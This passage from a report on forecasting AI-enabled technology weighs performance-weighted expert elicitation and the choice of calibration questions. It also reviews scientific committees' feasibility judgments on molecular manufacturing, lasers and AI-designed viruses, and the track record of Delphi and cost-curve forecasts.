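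Cooke replies that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and gives the example of a coin. One expert says it has an 80% chance of landing heads, and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the expert who favours heads gets four times the weight of the other. The combined forecast for heads rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, which leaves 32% for the tail that the analyst is about to test. Leaving out a head causes the opposite error, so the weighted forecast does worse than 50% every time.

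The bias is real and probably also affects Cooke's own 80% splits, though less, which would make the count of 42 wins slightly low. But its existence doesn't establish what Clemen or Lin and Cheng would have found without it. Colson and Cooke also report large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's scores and those from the standard software. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote most of the favourable evidence, although the data are public and the cross-validation code came from Eggstaff.

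Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, tested performance weights on eight groups, 58 people in total, who had answered 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef. The weights gave narrower ranges but hardly changed accuracy. Hemming and colleagues conclude that weighting can help but isn't guaranteed to. They didn't test the weights on new questions.

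### Experts who make the same mistake

The weights also ignore how similar the experts are. If three chemists trained in the same laboratory and share a wrong belief about tip wear, the model scores each separately and may count the same mistake three times. Cooke and colleagues note that researchers who checked the older data found few experts whose errors were strongly correlated across questions. Cooke and Goossens nevertheless rank dependence among the greatest unsolved problems of uncertainty analysis. For AI-enabled technology, the most worrying shared mistake is about AI, because a whole panel of chemists could underestimate it and still score well on chemistry.

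Calibration questions can overlap. A study of Dutch flood defences had 47 true values, but many were repeated measurements of something each expert had estimated only once. The analysts therefore counted the 47 values as ten when comparing the study with others. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a formal correction for questions that are not independent.

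### What to ask chemists and biologists

General knowledge questions won't do, since Colson and Cooke report that scores on them don't predict performance in an expert's own field. Hanea and Nane prefer questions about the same field as the target, with answers that arrive soon after the elicitation. Past results from the same field, or future results from a neighbouring one, are acceptable, while past results from a neighbouring field are a last resort. For a panel on AI-enabled technology, the questions could come from four places:

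| Source | Example | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished laboratory results | How many atoms did a microscope tip place, on average, before it wore out? | Knowledge of a specific obstacle | A panelist may have heard the result |
| Records of finished projects | How many months did a laboratory take to go from its first working device to one ten times larger? | Judgment of how long experiments take | The answer may be easy to look up |
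| Trials that report within six months | What percentage of patients will respond to a drug designed with AI? | Biologists' judgment of AI-designed products | Trials often report late |
| Benchmark scores due soon | What will the best AI model score on a given chemistry test on 1 June? | Knowledge of AI progress | One new model can decide several answers |

Trials that measure how much AI helps novices in a laboratory would be especially useful, because they test judgments of uplift directly. Unpublished results may be the best source of questions for chemists, since a cooperative laboratory could supply a dozen results in an afternoon. Waiting for new results is harder. Hemming and colleagues struggled to find questions that would resolve within three to six months, even about a closely monitored reef.

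The questions must draw on the experts' relevant knowledge. Cooke and Goossens describe a study that asked specialists in space debris how many tracked pieces had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The specialists didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers varied almost at random, so the scores were a poor guide to who could forecast debris over the next ten years. Similarly, a chemist might know exactly why molecular machines fail but be unable to estimate how many papers are published about them each year.

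Chemists and AI researchers should have separate calibration questions. Otherwise, a chemist's answer about chemical bonds could count for less because of a bad guess about an AI benchmark. Benchmark questions should also cover different abilities and dates, or ten of them may amount to a single question about the next model.

Hanea and Nane want calibration questions to have exactly the same form as the target questions, because skill at one kind of estimate may not carry over to another. The usual version of the classical model scores only ranges for continuous quantities. It can't score a chemist's estimate that there is a 45% chance of a machine by 2035, so the analyst should ask for quantiles of the number of years or the cost. Small counts are also a problem. If a chemist's median for the number of successes in ten attempts is one, the only lower whole number is zero, and using zero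 as the 5% quantile would imply a 5% chance of fewer than zero successes.

Someone from the field should check the questions in advance, but that person then can't join the panel. Losing a potential panelist matters when only a dozen people in the world place atoms professionally.

### From next year to 2050

Skill on calibration questions can carry over to the target questions when the two sets are similar and close in time. In a Dutch study that Cooke and Goossens describe, five property specialists estimated office rents in large cities as calibration questions, and rents for an investment firm's own buildings as targets. The actual rents became available a year later. Across both sets of questions, the performance-weighted forecast scored 0.82 for accuracy and the equally weighted forecast scored 0.005, although the equally weighted medians were slightly closer to the observed values.

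A study of invasive species in the Great Lakes is closer to the problem of forecasting AI-enabled technology. Nine experts answered 13 calibration questions about fishing, wildlife watching and water costs in 2006, before the official figures came out. They then forecast the same quantities for 2025 and estimated what those quantities would have been if ocean-going ships had never brought invasive species into the lakes. The model gave all the weight to two experts. The official figures for 2025 could now provide a rare test of whether those two experts' skill lasted. But nobody can check the estimates for lakes without the invasion, and the same is true of forecasts for a world with a million AI chemists if that world never arrives.

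There is good reason to doubt that skill at predicting next year's results extends to technologies decades away. Over six months, a chemist can predict well by knowing the current equipment and expecting little to change. Over 30 years, a discovery may make that equipment irrelevant, and expecting little to change could lead the chemist astray. A colleague who expects AI to transform the field may be worse at predicting next spring's results but better at predicting 2050. The classical model could give that colleague no weight. In 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, the model gave all the weight to one expert when it used the same weights for every question.

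Hemming and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how much calibration questions can differ from the target question and still be useful. Cooke and Goossens require that people consider performance on the calibration questions relevant to the target. If no such questions exist, they advise the analyst to choose a more modest aim, such as describing the range of views in the field. By that standard, performance weights are reasonable for estimating how long the next round of atom-placing experiments will take, but hard to defend for predicting when the machine will be finished.

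The analyst could therefore weight experts by performance for the near-term steps and equally for the distant ones, and publish the results of both weightings for every step. Calibration scores would still be useful for the distant questions, because a chemist whose 90% ranges miss half of next year's results is unlikely to have ranges wide enough for 2050. Readers should treat that chemist's long-range estimates as too confident. A good score on next year's results, however, would be little reason to trust a chemist's long-range estimates.

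## What scientific committees have concluded about feasibility

Governments that want to know whether a technology can be built usually appoint a committee and give it a written list of questions, called a charge. They have seldom asked for probabilities, and the text that the members agree on normally contains arguments and recommendations instead. Committees and similar groups have assessed molecular manufacturing, laser weapons, AI-designed viruses and mirror-image bacteria, and some of their conclusions can now be checked against later events.

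### A question that changed in Congress

In December 2003, the US Congress ordered the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to carry out a "one-time study" of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules fit together without a machine placing them, as they do in an ice crystal. According to the text of the law, reproduced by the National Academies, the study was to determine whether self-assembly could feasibly be used to manufacture materials and devices.

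The House of Representatives had wanted a study of machines that put molecules in place. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised that idea, wrote that a nanotechnology business association lobbied the Senate to replace the words "molecular manufacturing" with "molecular self-assembly" (reprinted on another blog as *molecular manufacturing*, 2010). The committee answered the law's question about self-assembly, then decided to take up the broader question as well.

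The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) lists 23 committee members, drawn from universities, IBM, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an accounting firm and a church in California. The committee's main job was to review a national research programme that spent about $1.1 billion a year, and its mix of members suited that job better than making a judgment about placing atoms. The committee held four public workshops and a series of closed meetings, and twelve outside reviewers commented on the draft in confidence.

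People on both sides of the argument were involved in the committee's report. Committee member Peter Diamandis was also a director of the Foresight Institute, which promotes molecular manufacturing, and the institute guessed that he had "a big role" in the relevant part. One reviewer was the chemist George Whitesides, whose opinion Britain's Royal Society had cited in a report that dismissed the idea. Readers can't tell what either of them changed, because everyone signed the same text.

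The workshop on molecular manufacturing took place in February 2005. Drexler argued that the goal was feasible, and the head of the government's nanotechnology coordination office agreed that it was important. Another speaker, David Berube, estimated that it was at least 50 years away, according to the Foresight Institute's *National Academy meeting on molecular manufacturing, part 2*. The day ended in what Keiper (2005), in *Molecular manufacturing*, called a "rambling discussion". The chapter that the committee published did not include Berube's estimate.

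### A factory that places molecules

Drexler's mature design is a desk-sized factory that would take in simple molecules made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and silicon. Vast numbers of tiny machines would build objects from a data file by holding reactive molecules and pressing them against a growing structure in a programmed order. Chemists call this mechanosynthesis, because mechanical positioning decides which bonds form. In ordinary chemistry, molecules meet by drifting in a liquid or gas.

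GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a short overview from 2015, lists the performance that Drexler calculated in the 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Each device would perform more than a million operations a second, and the factory would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours). A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. At a million operations a second, one device completes 10¹⁰ operations in 10,000 seconds, so if each operation places one atom, the factory needs about five million billion devices. Drexler also calculated that such factories could double in number in under three hours.

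### "Cannot be reliably predicted"

The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of the larger report, finds self-assembly feasible for materials and for devices of moderate complexity, but errors limit anything more complex. If each part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, about 90% of products with 1,000 parts will be flawless, but only about 1 in 22,000 products with 100,000 parts will be. Practical factories, like living cells, therefore sort and correct as they go.

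The committee accepted that the arguments for Drexler's machines used established science, but was concerned that many of the key ideas had never been demonstrated in a laboratory. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable once built, but not how to build it. The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of chemical reactions such machines could perform, or their error rates, speed and energy efficiency, so nobody could predict how perfect or complex their products would be. It also concluded that nobody could predict which line of research would be best.

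It compared the proposal with Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets and with studies of space elevators. Rockets have reached space, but no one has built a space elevator, so the comparison doesn't help predict whether molecular manufacturing will be achieved.

The chapter contains one date, but for a different technology, chipmaking. Chip factories in 2006 made features 90 nanometres wide by projecting patterns onto silicon. The committee noted that if the smallest feature kept halving every five years, industry would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years. Eight halvings take 90 nanometres down to 0.35, close to the spacing between atoms. The committee warned that the real course would depend on things nobody could predict, including whether chipmakers would still have a reason to shrink their products.

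For molecular manufacturing, the committee recommended funding experiments. It said researchers should define some basic steps critical to the long-term goal and outline "proof-of-principle" studies that would be valuable in their own right. But it did not name any such experiments or say what result would count as success.

Nelson and Shipbaugh had reached a similar conclusion for RAND eleven years earlier. In *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing* (1995), they judged the field too immature for a credible road map and called for a careful feasibility assessment, partly so that foreign competitors would not surprise the United States. The council's chapter came closest to that assessment, and it also ended with a call for more research.

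### Two readings of the same pages

The Foresight Institute thought the chapter "quite good" compared with earlier reports from Washington, and Drexler called it the most credible study of the subject to date. He admitted that its tone was sceptical, but argued that the committee had listed work not yet done and had found no errors. He also wrote in his summary that the committee found that the analysis "addresses the major technical questions", which is a generous reading, since the committee said only that its proponents had provided technical arguments.

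GiveWell read the same chapter as inconclusive. It agreed that the committee had found no specific technical flaw, but stressed that the committee did not think the calculations could predict what real machines would do. Both readings are fair, which is a weakness in the chapter, because a sponsor could quote the accepted science to justify funding the work or the four unpredictable quantities to justify declining.

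The physicist Richard Jones had already shown how a sceptic could be more useful. *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, apparently written in late 2005, sets out six doubts and pairs each with research that could settle it:

- Small, strained machine parts might rearrange their surfaces into something else. Quantum-chemical calculations on particular parts would test this.
- Heat makes parts of this size wobble, so a complex mechanism might not hold its tolerances. Simulations should include the wobble of the supports as well.
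- Friction might heat the machines too much. Where Jones could compare the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* with simulations, the estimates were much too low.
- The proposed motor exists only in outline and needs a design that specifies every atom.
- The machines need an extreme vacuum, but must also take in raw materials. Someone should design a valve that admits one chosen molecule and keeps out all water and oxygen.
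- Nobody has shown a path from today's tools to the first machine.

In the comments, Jones imagined refereeing a $50 million proposal to develop the technology. Jones would reject it, award $2 million for these preliminary studies, and ask the applicants to come back in two years. This recommendation is much clearer than the committee's because it gives an amount, a list of tests and a date for a second review.

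The US government did not follow the committee's advice. In January 2010, Keiper complained in The New Atlantis that no federal money had gone even to the basic experiments the council had called for. Jones replied that the government had no doubt funded some work on chemical reactions under scanning microscopes, but that the approach had proved harder and less useful than people expected.

### The laboratory record, twenty years on

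CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, reported the most relevant experiments in 2026, with support from the Canadian government and a banknote printer. Two of the co-authors, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, have long advocated molecular manufacturing.

An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a flat surface. The company reverses this arrangement by moving a flat silicon chip over a surface on which tall molecules stand upright. Each molecule serves as both the microscope's tip and a chemical tool. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that carries two carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom.

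The researchers first remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip's coating to expose a reactive spot, then strip the iodine from the tool. They line up the two, switch off the voltage, and bring the surfaces together, going 0.05 nanometres deeper on each attempt and taking an image after it. When the carbon bonds to the silicon and they pull the chip away, the carbon usually stays behind. It stayed in the intended position in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The researchers also made an X from nine pairs of carbon atoms, and placed one pair on top of another to make a chain of four.

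The experiments bear on an objection that the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley raised to Drexler's proposal in a published debate, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced by Baum (2003). Smalley argued that a tool's "fingers" would be too fat to control all the atoms involved and too sticky to let go of them. *Mechanosynthesis*, an article in a cryonics newsletter that favours the technology, concludes that these have turned out to be design problems rather than fundamental barriers, at least in systems this simple. The evidence supports that conclusion for these few reactions.

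It also supports the committee's demand for experiments. In a simple calculation, the bond between the carbon and the tool has a strength of 5.200 electronvolts, and the bond between the carbon and the chip has a strength of 5.139. The bond to the chip is slightly weaker, so one might have expected it to break first and the carbon to leave with the tool. In practice, the bond to the tool nearly always broke. Fuller simulations reproduce the transfer, but a chemist in 2006 with only the bond strengths could easily have guessed wrong.

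Success depends heavily on the surface and the tool's design. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on bare silicon, without the prepared spots, the same tool left carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. Often it tore out a silicon atom instead. The researchers then replaced the germanium atom at the tool's core with carbon and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, though even 163 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2%.

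These results can be set beside the quantities that the committee called unpredictable:

| Quantity | What the proposal needs | Laboratory record in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of reactions | Enough to build a wide range of products | Removing hydrogen or silicon, placing carbon pairs, extending a chain to four carbons |
| Error rate | Very low | None seen in 163 silicon removals; 7% for a first carbon pair; 16% for the last step of an eight-carbon pattern |
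| Speed | Over a million operations a second per device | One tool at a time, with pauses for images |
| Energy efficiency | Near-perfect | Apparatus that runs at 4 to 77 kelvin in a vacuum |
| Size of product | Kilograms | 18 carbon atoms |

Suppose the 1,000-atom machine from earlier sections placed carbon in pairs, which would take 500 operations, and that each failure left two atoms wrong. The test allows ten wrong atoms, or five failures, but at 93% success the machine would have about 33. Unless it could repair its mistakes, it would need to succeed about 99% of the time to have a better than even chance of passing. Blue and colleagues did remove some stray silicon atoms, which they describe as a preliminary form of error correction. But their structures lie on or just below a flat surface, and success fell as the carbon patterns grew. The four steps to the eight-carbon pattern succeeded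 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time, so about 70% of attempts at the whole sequence would work.

All of this comes from one company with a stake in the result. It doesn't contradict the committee's finding that nobody could reliably predict the outcome in 2006, but no result could have, even if the company had built a factory by 2026 or every experiment had failed.

### Lasers a hundred times too weak

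The American Physical Society's 1987 study of directed-energy weapons shows how specific a committee can be about feasibility. In 1983, President Reagan had proposed defending the United States against nuclear missiles, and some of the plans relied on lasers or particle beams. The society's study group, led by Nicolaas Bloembergen and Kumar Patel, asked what each device could already do, calculated what a weapon would have to do, and gave the difference in orders of magnitude.

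Hydrogen fluoride lasers needed at least two orders of magnitude more power to destroy missiles during launch. Excimer lasers, which fire pulses of ultraviolet light, fell short by at least four orders of magnitude. Neutral particle beams needed a hundredfold increase in both voltage and the share of time they could operate. The group estimated that, even in the best circumstances, the country would need at least a decade of intensive research just to make an informed decision about such weapons.

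The missile defence programme ended in 1993 without deploying any of them. In February 2010, a megawatt-class laser on a converted Boeing 747 destroyed a ballistic missile in a test, though over a far shorter range than the space weapons would have needed. The Pentagon cancelled the aircraft at the end of 2011. The estimate of "a decade or more" has held up well, but it was cautious because it set no upper limit.

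The gaps between current and required performance were more useful than the date. A reader in 1995 could look up the power of the best hydrogen fluoride laser and see how much of the hundredfold gap remained. The nanotechnology committee could have made a similar comparison, because *Nanosystems* gave the requirements and laboratories could have supplied their current performance. Even a statement that the requirement was a million operations a second, and that laboratories could manage one every few hours, would have been more useful to Congress than "cannot be reliably predicted".

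However, the size of a gap in orders of magnitude does not determine how many years it will take to close. Engineers might close a gap of four orders of magnitude in a decade if a known method scales up, or they might never close the last factor of two. The physicists gave no probabilities for these outcomes, so readers had to estimate them.

### Two recent judgments in biology

In March 2025, a committee of the US National Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. The committee concluded that AI tools could design simple biological structures, such as single molecules, but that no existing tool could design a new virus. It also found no suitable data for training such a tool.

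Six months later, in September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues reported in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* that AI had designed complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked. The committee's judgment of what AI could do may have been accurate when it was published, but it was soon out of date.

Whether the result contradicts the committee's judgment depends on what counts as a new virus. The AI's designs followed the pattern of a small, well-studied bacteriophage, so a defender of the committee could call them variations on a known virus. The result is also weak evidence about viruses that infect people. The committee could have made this easier to settle by defining "new", perhaps by how far a genome must differ from any known one. It could also have given a probability that its judgment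 would still hold a year later.

The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be built from their mirror images. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned that such a bacterium might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and argued that nobody should create one. They thought it was probably at least a decade away and would take large investments and major technical advances. That time estimate may take decades to check.

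"At least a decade" gives only a lower bound. Two authors could both sign that sentence even if one put the chance by 2034 at 5% and the other at 40%. The difference may not matter to a funding agency, since the authors' case for stopping early holds at either figure. It would matter to someone planning defences, or to anyone who wanted to know how much AI might shorten the decade. The authors could have given 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the date, first at the present pace of research and then with a stated amount of help from AI.

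### What a panel could have told Congress in 2006

A structured elicitation on molecular manufacturing would have recorded the disagreement that the committee's text obscured. Drexler, Jones and Berube could each have given a private probability for the same steps, with reasons. The questions might have included whether any laboratory would place carbon at chosen sites on silicon with over 90% success by 2016, and whether one would do so by 2026. The Canadian results would now settle the second question as "yes". An expert who had given it 20% would get a Brier score of 0.64, and one who had given it 70% would get 0.09.

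The panel could also have separated the difficulty of the work from the chance that anyone would pay for it. In 2015, for example, Drexler and a colleague suggested to GiveWell that a powerful form of the technology might arrive within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other people GiveWell interviewed expected it to take longer. The decade has passed without the technology, but the investment and agreement never came either, so the forecast remains untested. If the panel had given one probability with $100 million of funding and another without it, Congress could at least have seen how much difference the money was expected to make.

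Experts could have given ranges even for the four unpredictable quantities. Suppose an expert's 90% range for the attainable speed ran from one operation an hour to a million a second, a factor of almost four billion. That is close to saying "I don't know", but readers can see how uncertain the expert is and compare the range with a colleague's narrower one. They couldn't make that comparison if both experts said only that the speed "cannot be reliably predicted".

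No panel in 2006 could have supplied the 93% figure, though. Nobody had built the tool, and averaging twenty chemists' guesses would not have revealed which bond breaks when the tool pulls away. Calibration questions would also have been hard to find, because so few laboratories had tried such reactions. A panel could have told Congress which experiment was most likely to change the experts' minds and roughly how much money it was worth, but someone would still have had to run the experiment.

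## How forecasts of technology cost and arrival have turned out

Committees rarely set dates, but other groups of experts have been giving years, prices and probabilities for new technologies since the 1960s. Many of the dates they gave have passed, so we can see which kinds of forecast were accurate.

### RAND looks ahead to the year 2000

In 1963 and 1964, RAND used its Delphi method to forecast the next fifty years. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. The organisers approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of those 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires, roughly two months apart, and 14 or 15 people typically replied.

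The science panel first suggested inventions that the world needed and that might be feasible within fifty years. The organisers cut the list to 49 and asked how likely each invention was to arrive in each of several periods. They used the answers to work out the year by which each expert thought an invention had an even chance of arriving. The table shows some results from the science, space and automation panels.

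| Event | Median year | Middle half of the panel | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide satellite communication | 1968 | 1967–1970 | In service by 1969 |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No power plant yet |
| Affordable control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not achieved |
| A machine that understands IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Nothing close by 2000 |
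| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not achieved |
| Commercial travel by ballistic rocket | 2000 | 1985–never | Not achieved |

The satellite forecast was good, but it covered only four years, and the space specialists knew the official timetable. They were far too optimistic about what would happen beyond that timetable, expecting a permanent Moon base and crewed flybys of Mars and Venus by 1984, and people on Mars by 2000.

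RAND's own retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman 2020), is more favorable, listing artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automatic translation among the successes. But this short article picks out examples, so it can't give a success rate. It also shows that the experts sometimes expected too little change. They predicted a world population of 8 billion by 2100, and it had already reached 7.8 billion in 2020.

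The panels did allow for delay. For events the panels expected by 2000, Gordon and Helmer found that the year by which the experts felt 90% sure was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year by which they saw an even chance. The panel put an even chance of fusion power 22 years ahead, so at the typical ratio it would have been 90% sure of it by about 2004. Fusion power is still not available, more than sixty years after the forecast.

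Agreement among the experts did not indicate accuracy. When organisers repeated a question, the range covering the middle half of the answers typically narrowed to about five-eighths of its original width. For the IQ machine, this range ran from 1985 to 2025 in the third questionnaire. The organisers then explained that "comprehends" meant only the ability to answer printed questions, and the new range ran from 1984 to 2000. Machines that could read and answer such tests arrived in the 2020s, within the earlier range but outside the revised one.

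Wording could also change an answer by decades. The science panel's median year for widespread use of drugs that alter personality went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983 as the organisers reworded the question. The panel's membership also changed between rounds, so Gordon and Helmer could not say how much of the shift came from the wording. They acknowledged this and other faults, including questions that asked for the exact date of something that would happen gradually.

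Sackman was harsher in *Delphi Assessment* (1974), also published by RAND, calling the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. For *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977), researchers asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi study to review their predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors were thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

### Seven in ten, eventually

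Japan has the longest record of such forecasts, because its government has run a large Delphi survey about every five years since 1971. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that expert panels reviewing the first five surveys judged about 70% of the topics fully or partly realised.

That figure depends heavily on the word "partly". Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results of checks made about twenty years after each survey:

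| Survey | Topics | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The 1992 survey was right one time in ten if only full successes count, and two times in three if partial successes count too. The fall in full successes from 28% to 10% doesn't necessarily mean that the experts got worse, because later surveys included more basic science and different people judged the results.

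The reviewers did not compare the predicted years with the actual ones, because it was often hard to say when a technology had arrived. The 70% therefore measures whether things happened and gives little information about when. Dates for individual topics could be too early or too late. Experts in the 1992 survey expected treatments that stop cancer from spreading by 2007. Every survey has postponed this topic, and experts in the ninth, held in 2009, expected a preventive drug to be developed by 2023 and in general use by 2032. Experts who answered just before the announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997 expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015. Yokoo blames the use of medians, which can hide a far-sighted minority.

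Some forecasts failed because a different technology met the same need. The 1992 survey forecast that a digital telephone network called ISDN would link almost every country by 2004, and the reviewers marked this as unrealised because an alternative had replaced it. If the question had been about fast data links between countries, using any technology, the answer would have been much closer to "yes". The test for the 1,000-atom machine avoids this problem as long as it specifies the finished structure and not the method.

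### Whether and when

In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. As Coefficient Giving describes, Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?" By their average ratings, about 45% of the forecasts were accurate. Kahn and Wiener's wording implied that 90% to 95% would be, so they were badly overconfident.

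Accuracy differed widely between fields. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) finds that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with less than half in all other fields. Albright attributes this to computers already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow. Yokoo also reports that a high share of topics in information technology were fully realised, and a low share in transport and energy.

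Military forecasts show the same split. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* reports an average accuracy of 0.76 for forecasts made in the 1990s about 2020, and finds "informational" technologies significantly easier to forecast than "physical" ones. It also reports that 89% of the forecasts named lines of research that have materialised or "remain promising". That standard is generous, because a technology can remain promising for decades without arriving, as fusion power has since the 1950s. A machine that places atoms is a physical technology, so its forecasters should expect to do worse than these averages.

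Experts may be better at predicting whether something will happen than when. Fye (2013) compared nine features of technology forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were the most accurate, but expert forecasts had the highest number of events that happened, possibly because experts choose safer events to forecast. Still, the result fits the Japanese record and supports asking a panel about feasibility, even if the dates need another method.

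In a review of long-range forecasts for Coefficient Giving, Mullins also found that trend analysis was more accurate than expert opinion. Forecast dates that were wrong were as likely to be too early as too late, so an analyst can't correct a panel's dates just by adding ten years to each.

### Costs that fall with practice

The most useful trend for forecasting costs is Wright's law, named after an engineer who studied aircraft production in the 1930s. Each time the total number of units ever made doubles, the cost of a unit falls by a fixed share, called the learning rate:

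new cost = old cost × (1 − learning rate)^doublings

Suppose a device costs $100 when manufacturers have made 1,000 of them, and the learning rate is 20%. The cost should be $80 when they have made 2,000, $64 at 4,000 and about $51 at 8,000. At 10,000, after 3.3 doublings, it should be about $48. Small differences in the learning rate compound. After ten doublings the device would cost about $11, compared with about $20 at a learning rate of 15% and less than $6 at 25%.

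Under Moore's law, in its general form, cost falls by a fixed share each year. The two laws agree if production grows at a steady rate. In the example, if the total number made grows by 30% a year, it doubles every 2.6 years, and Wright's law predicts that cost will fall by about 8% a year. The laws differ when production suddenly speeds up, because only Wright's law predicts that cost will then fall faster. Analysts can turn either law's forecast into a range by looking at how far past costs have strayed from the curve.

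In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts from experts and from both laws with the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The forecasts were based on information available in various past years. The laws' ranges contained the actual cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer to it, but every method underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Despite their poorer record, the experts generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 than the laws did.

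The results for the six technologies are not independent. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from CMCC, one co-author's institute, the researchers note that they studied "a particular period of time" and "correlated energy technologies". A worldwide push for clean energy could have made several costs fall faster than expected at the same time. In another period, the same formulas might have overestimated how fast costs would fall.

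### Wind power overtakes its forecast

Surveys of wind specialists in 2015 and 2020 show how quickly experts' long-run estimates can go out of date. The 2015 panel expected the cost of wind energy to fall by 35% to 41% by 2050. According to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, the 2020 panel expected a further fall of 37% to 49% by the same year. That would leave the cost in 2050 at half what the first panel predicted.

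On these rounded figures, wind power in 2020 was already slightly cheaper than the 2015 panel had expected it to be in 2050. If a 37% fall from the 2020 cost brings it to half of the old forecast, the 2020 cost was 0.50/0.63, or 79%, of that forecast. If the fall is 49%, the 2020 cost was 0.50/0.51, or 98%.

The second panel's percentages were not much larger than the first's, so most of the revision came from the lower starting point. After five years of rapid progress, the experts expected much slower progress over the next thirty. They may be right, since the easiest improvements often come first, or they may have underestimated future progress, as the 2015 panel did.

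The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir suggests a social reason for such caution. He told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that a cost will fall by 80% in ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast. Private answers should reduce that fear, which is one argument for the anonymity of Delphi and IDEA.

But trends can also stop. Gambhir (2021) warns that material shortages or basic limits on efficiency might prevent costs from falling as they have before, and solar panel prices did rise in early 2021 when polysilicon became expensive. Experts can foresee such limits before they appear in the data, but they can also be too optimistic. In the tournament on existential risk, they expected the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be less than half of what it turned out to be. That industry was much younger than wind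 power and had less price history to temper their optimism.

### Adding people who know about markets and laws

A subsidy or a trade war can change a technology's cost as much as a laboratory result can, but engineers may overlook such factors. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Tamara Savage, Alex Davis and colleagues, 2021) proposes a hybrid method. Technical experts give their forecasts, and people who know about policy, economics and technology adoption describe what else could speed up or slow down the work. The two groups then exchange views repeatedly, and the technical experts revise their estimates.

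In a pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on these outside factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help. Past ranges have been too narrow, so this is a step in the right direction. But people can widen their ranges without learning anything, and a wider range is better only if it contains the true value more often. A fair test would use the method to forecast costs that will be known within a year or two, and compare the results with forecasts from Wright's law and from unaided experts.

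For the molecular machine, the briefing could cover who might pay for the work, whether a government might restrict it, and how fast laboratories could buy equipment. The chemists would still identify the technical obstacles. Someone with experience in industrial policy might point out that the second laboratory needed to confirm the result has no reason to spend five years building a copy.

### A quantum computer that breaks encryption

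Nobody has built a quantum computer that can break today's encryption, so there is no price history, but there is a clear milestone. The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation that studies financial risk, surveys specialists every year for its *Quantum Threat Timeline Report*. It asks them how likely it is that a quantum computer able to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number within 24 hours will exist in 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years.

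The respondents choose from seven bins: less than 1%, less than 5%, less than 30%, about 50%, more than 70%, more than 95% and more than 99%. An expert who chooses "less than 30%" presumably means something between 5% and 30%. The organisers therefore publish two averages, one using the low end of each bin and one using the high end. If ten experts all chose "less than 30%", the averages would be 5% and 30%. The gap between the averages comes from the width of the bins, not from disagreement among the experts.

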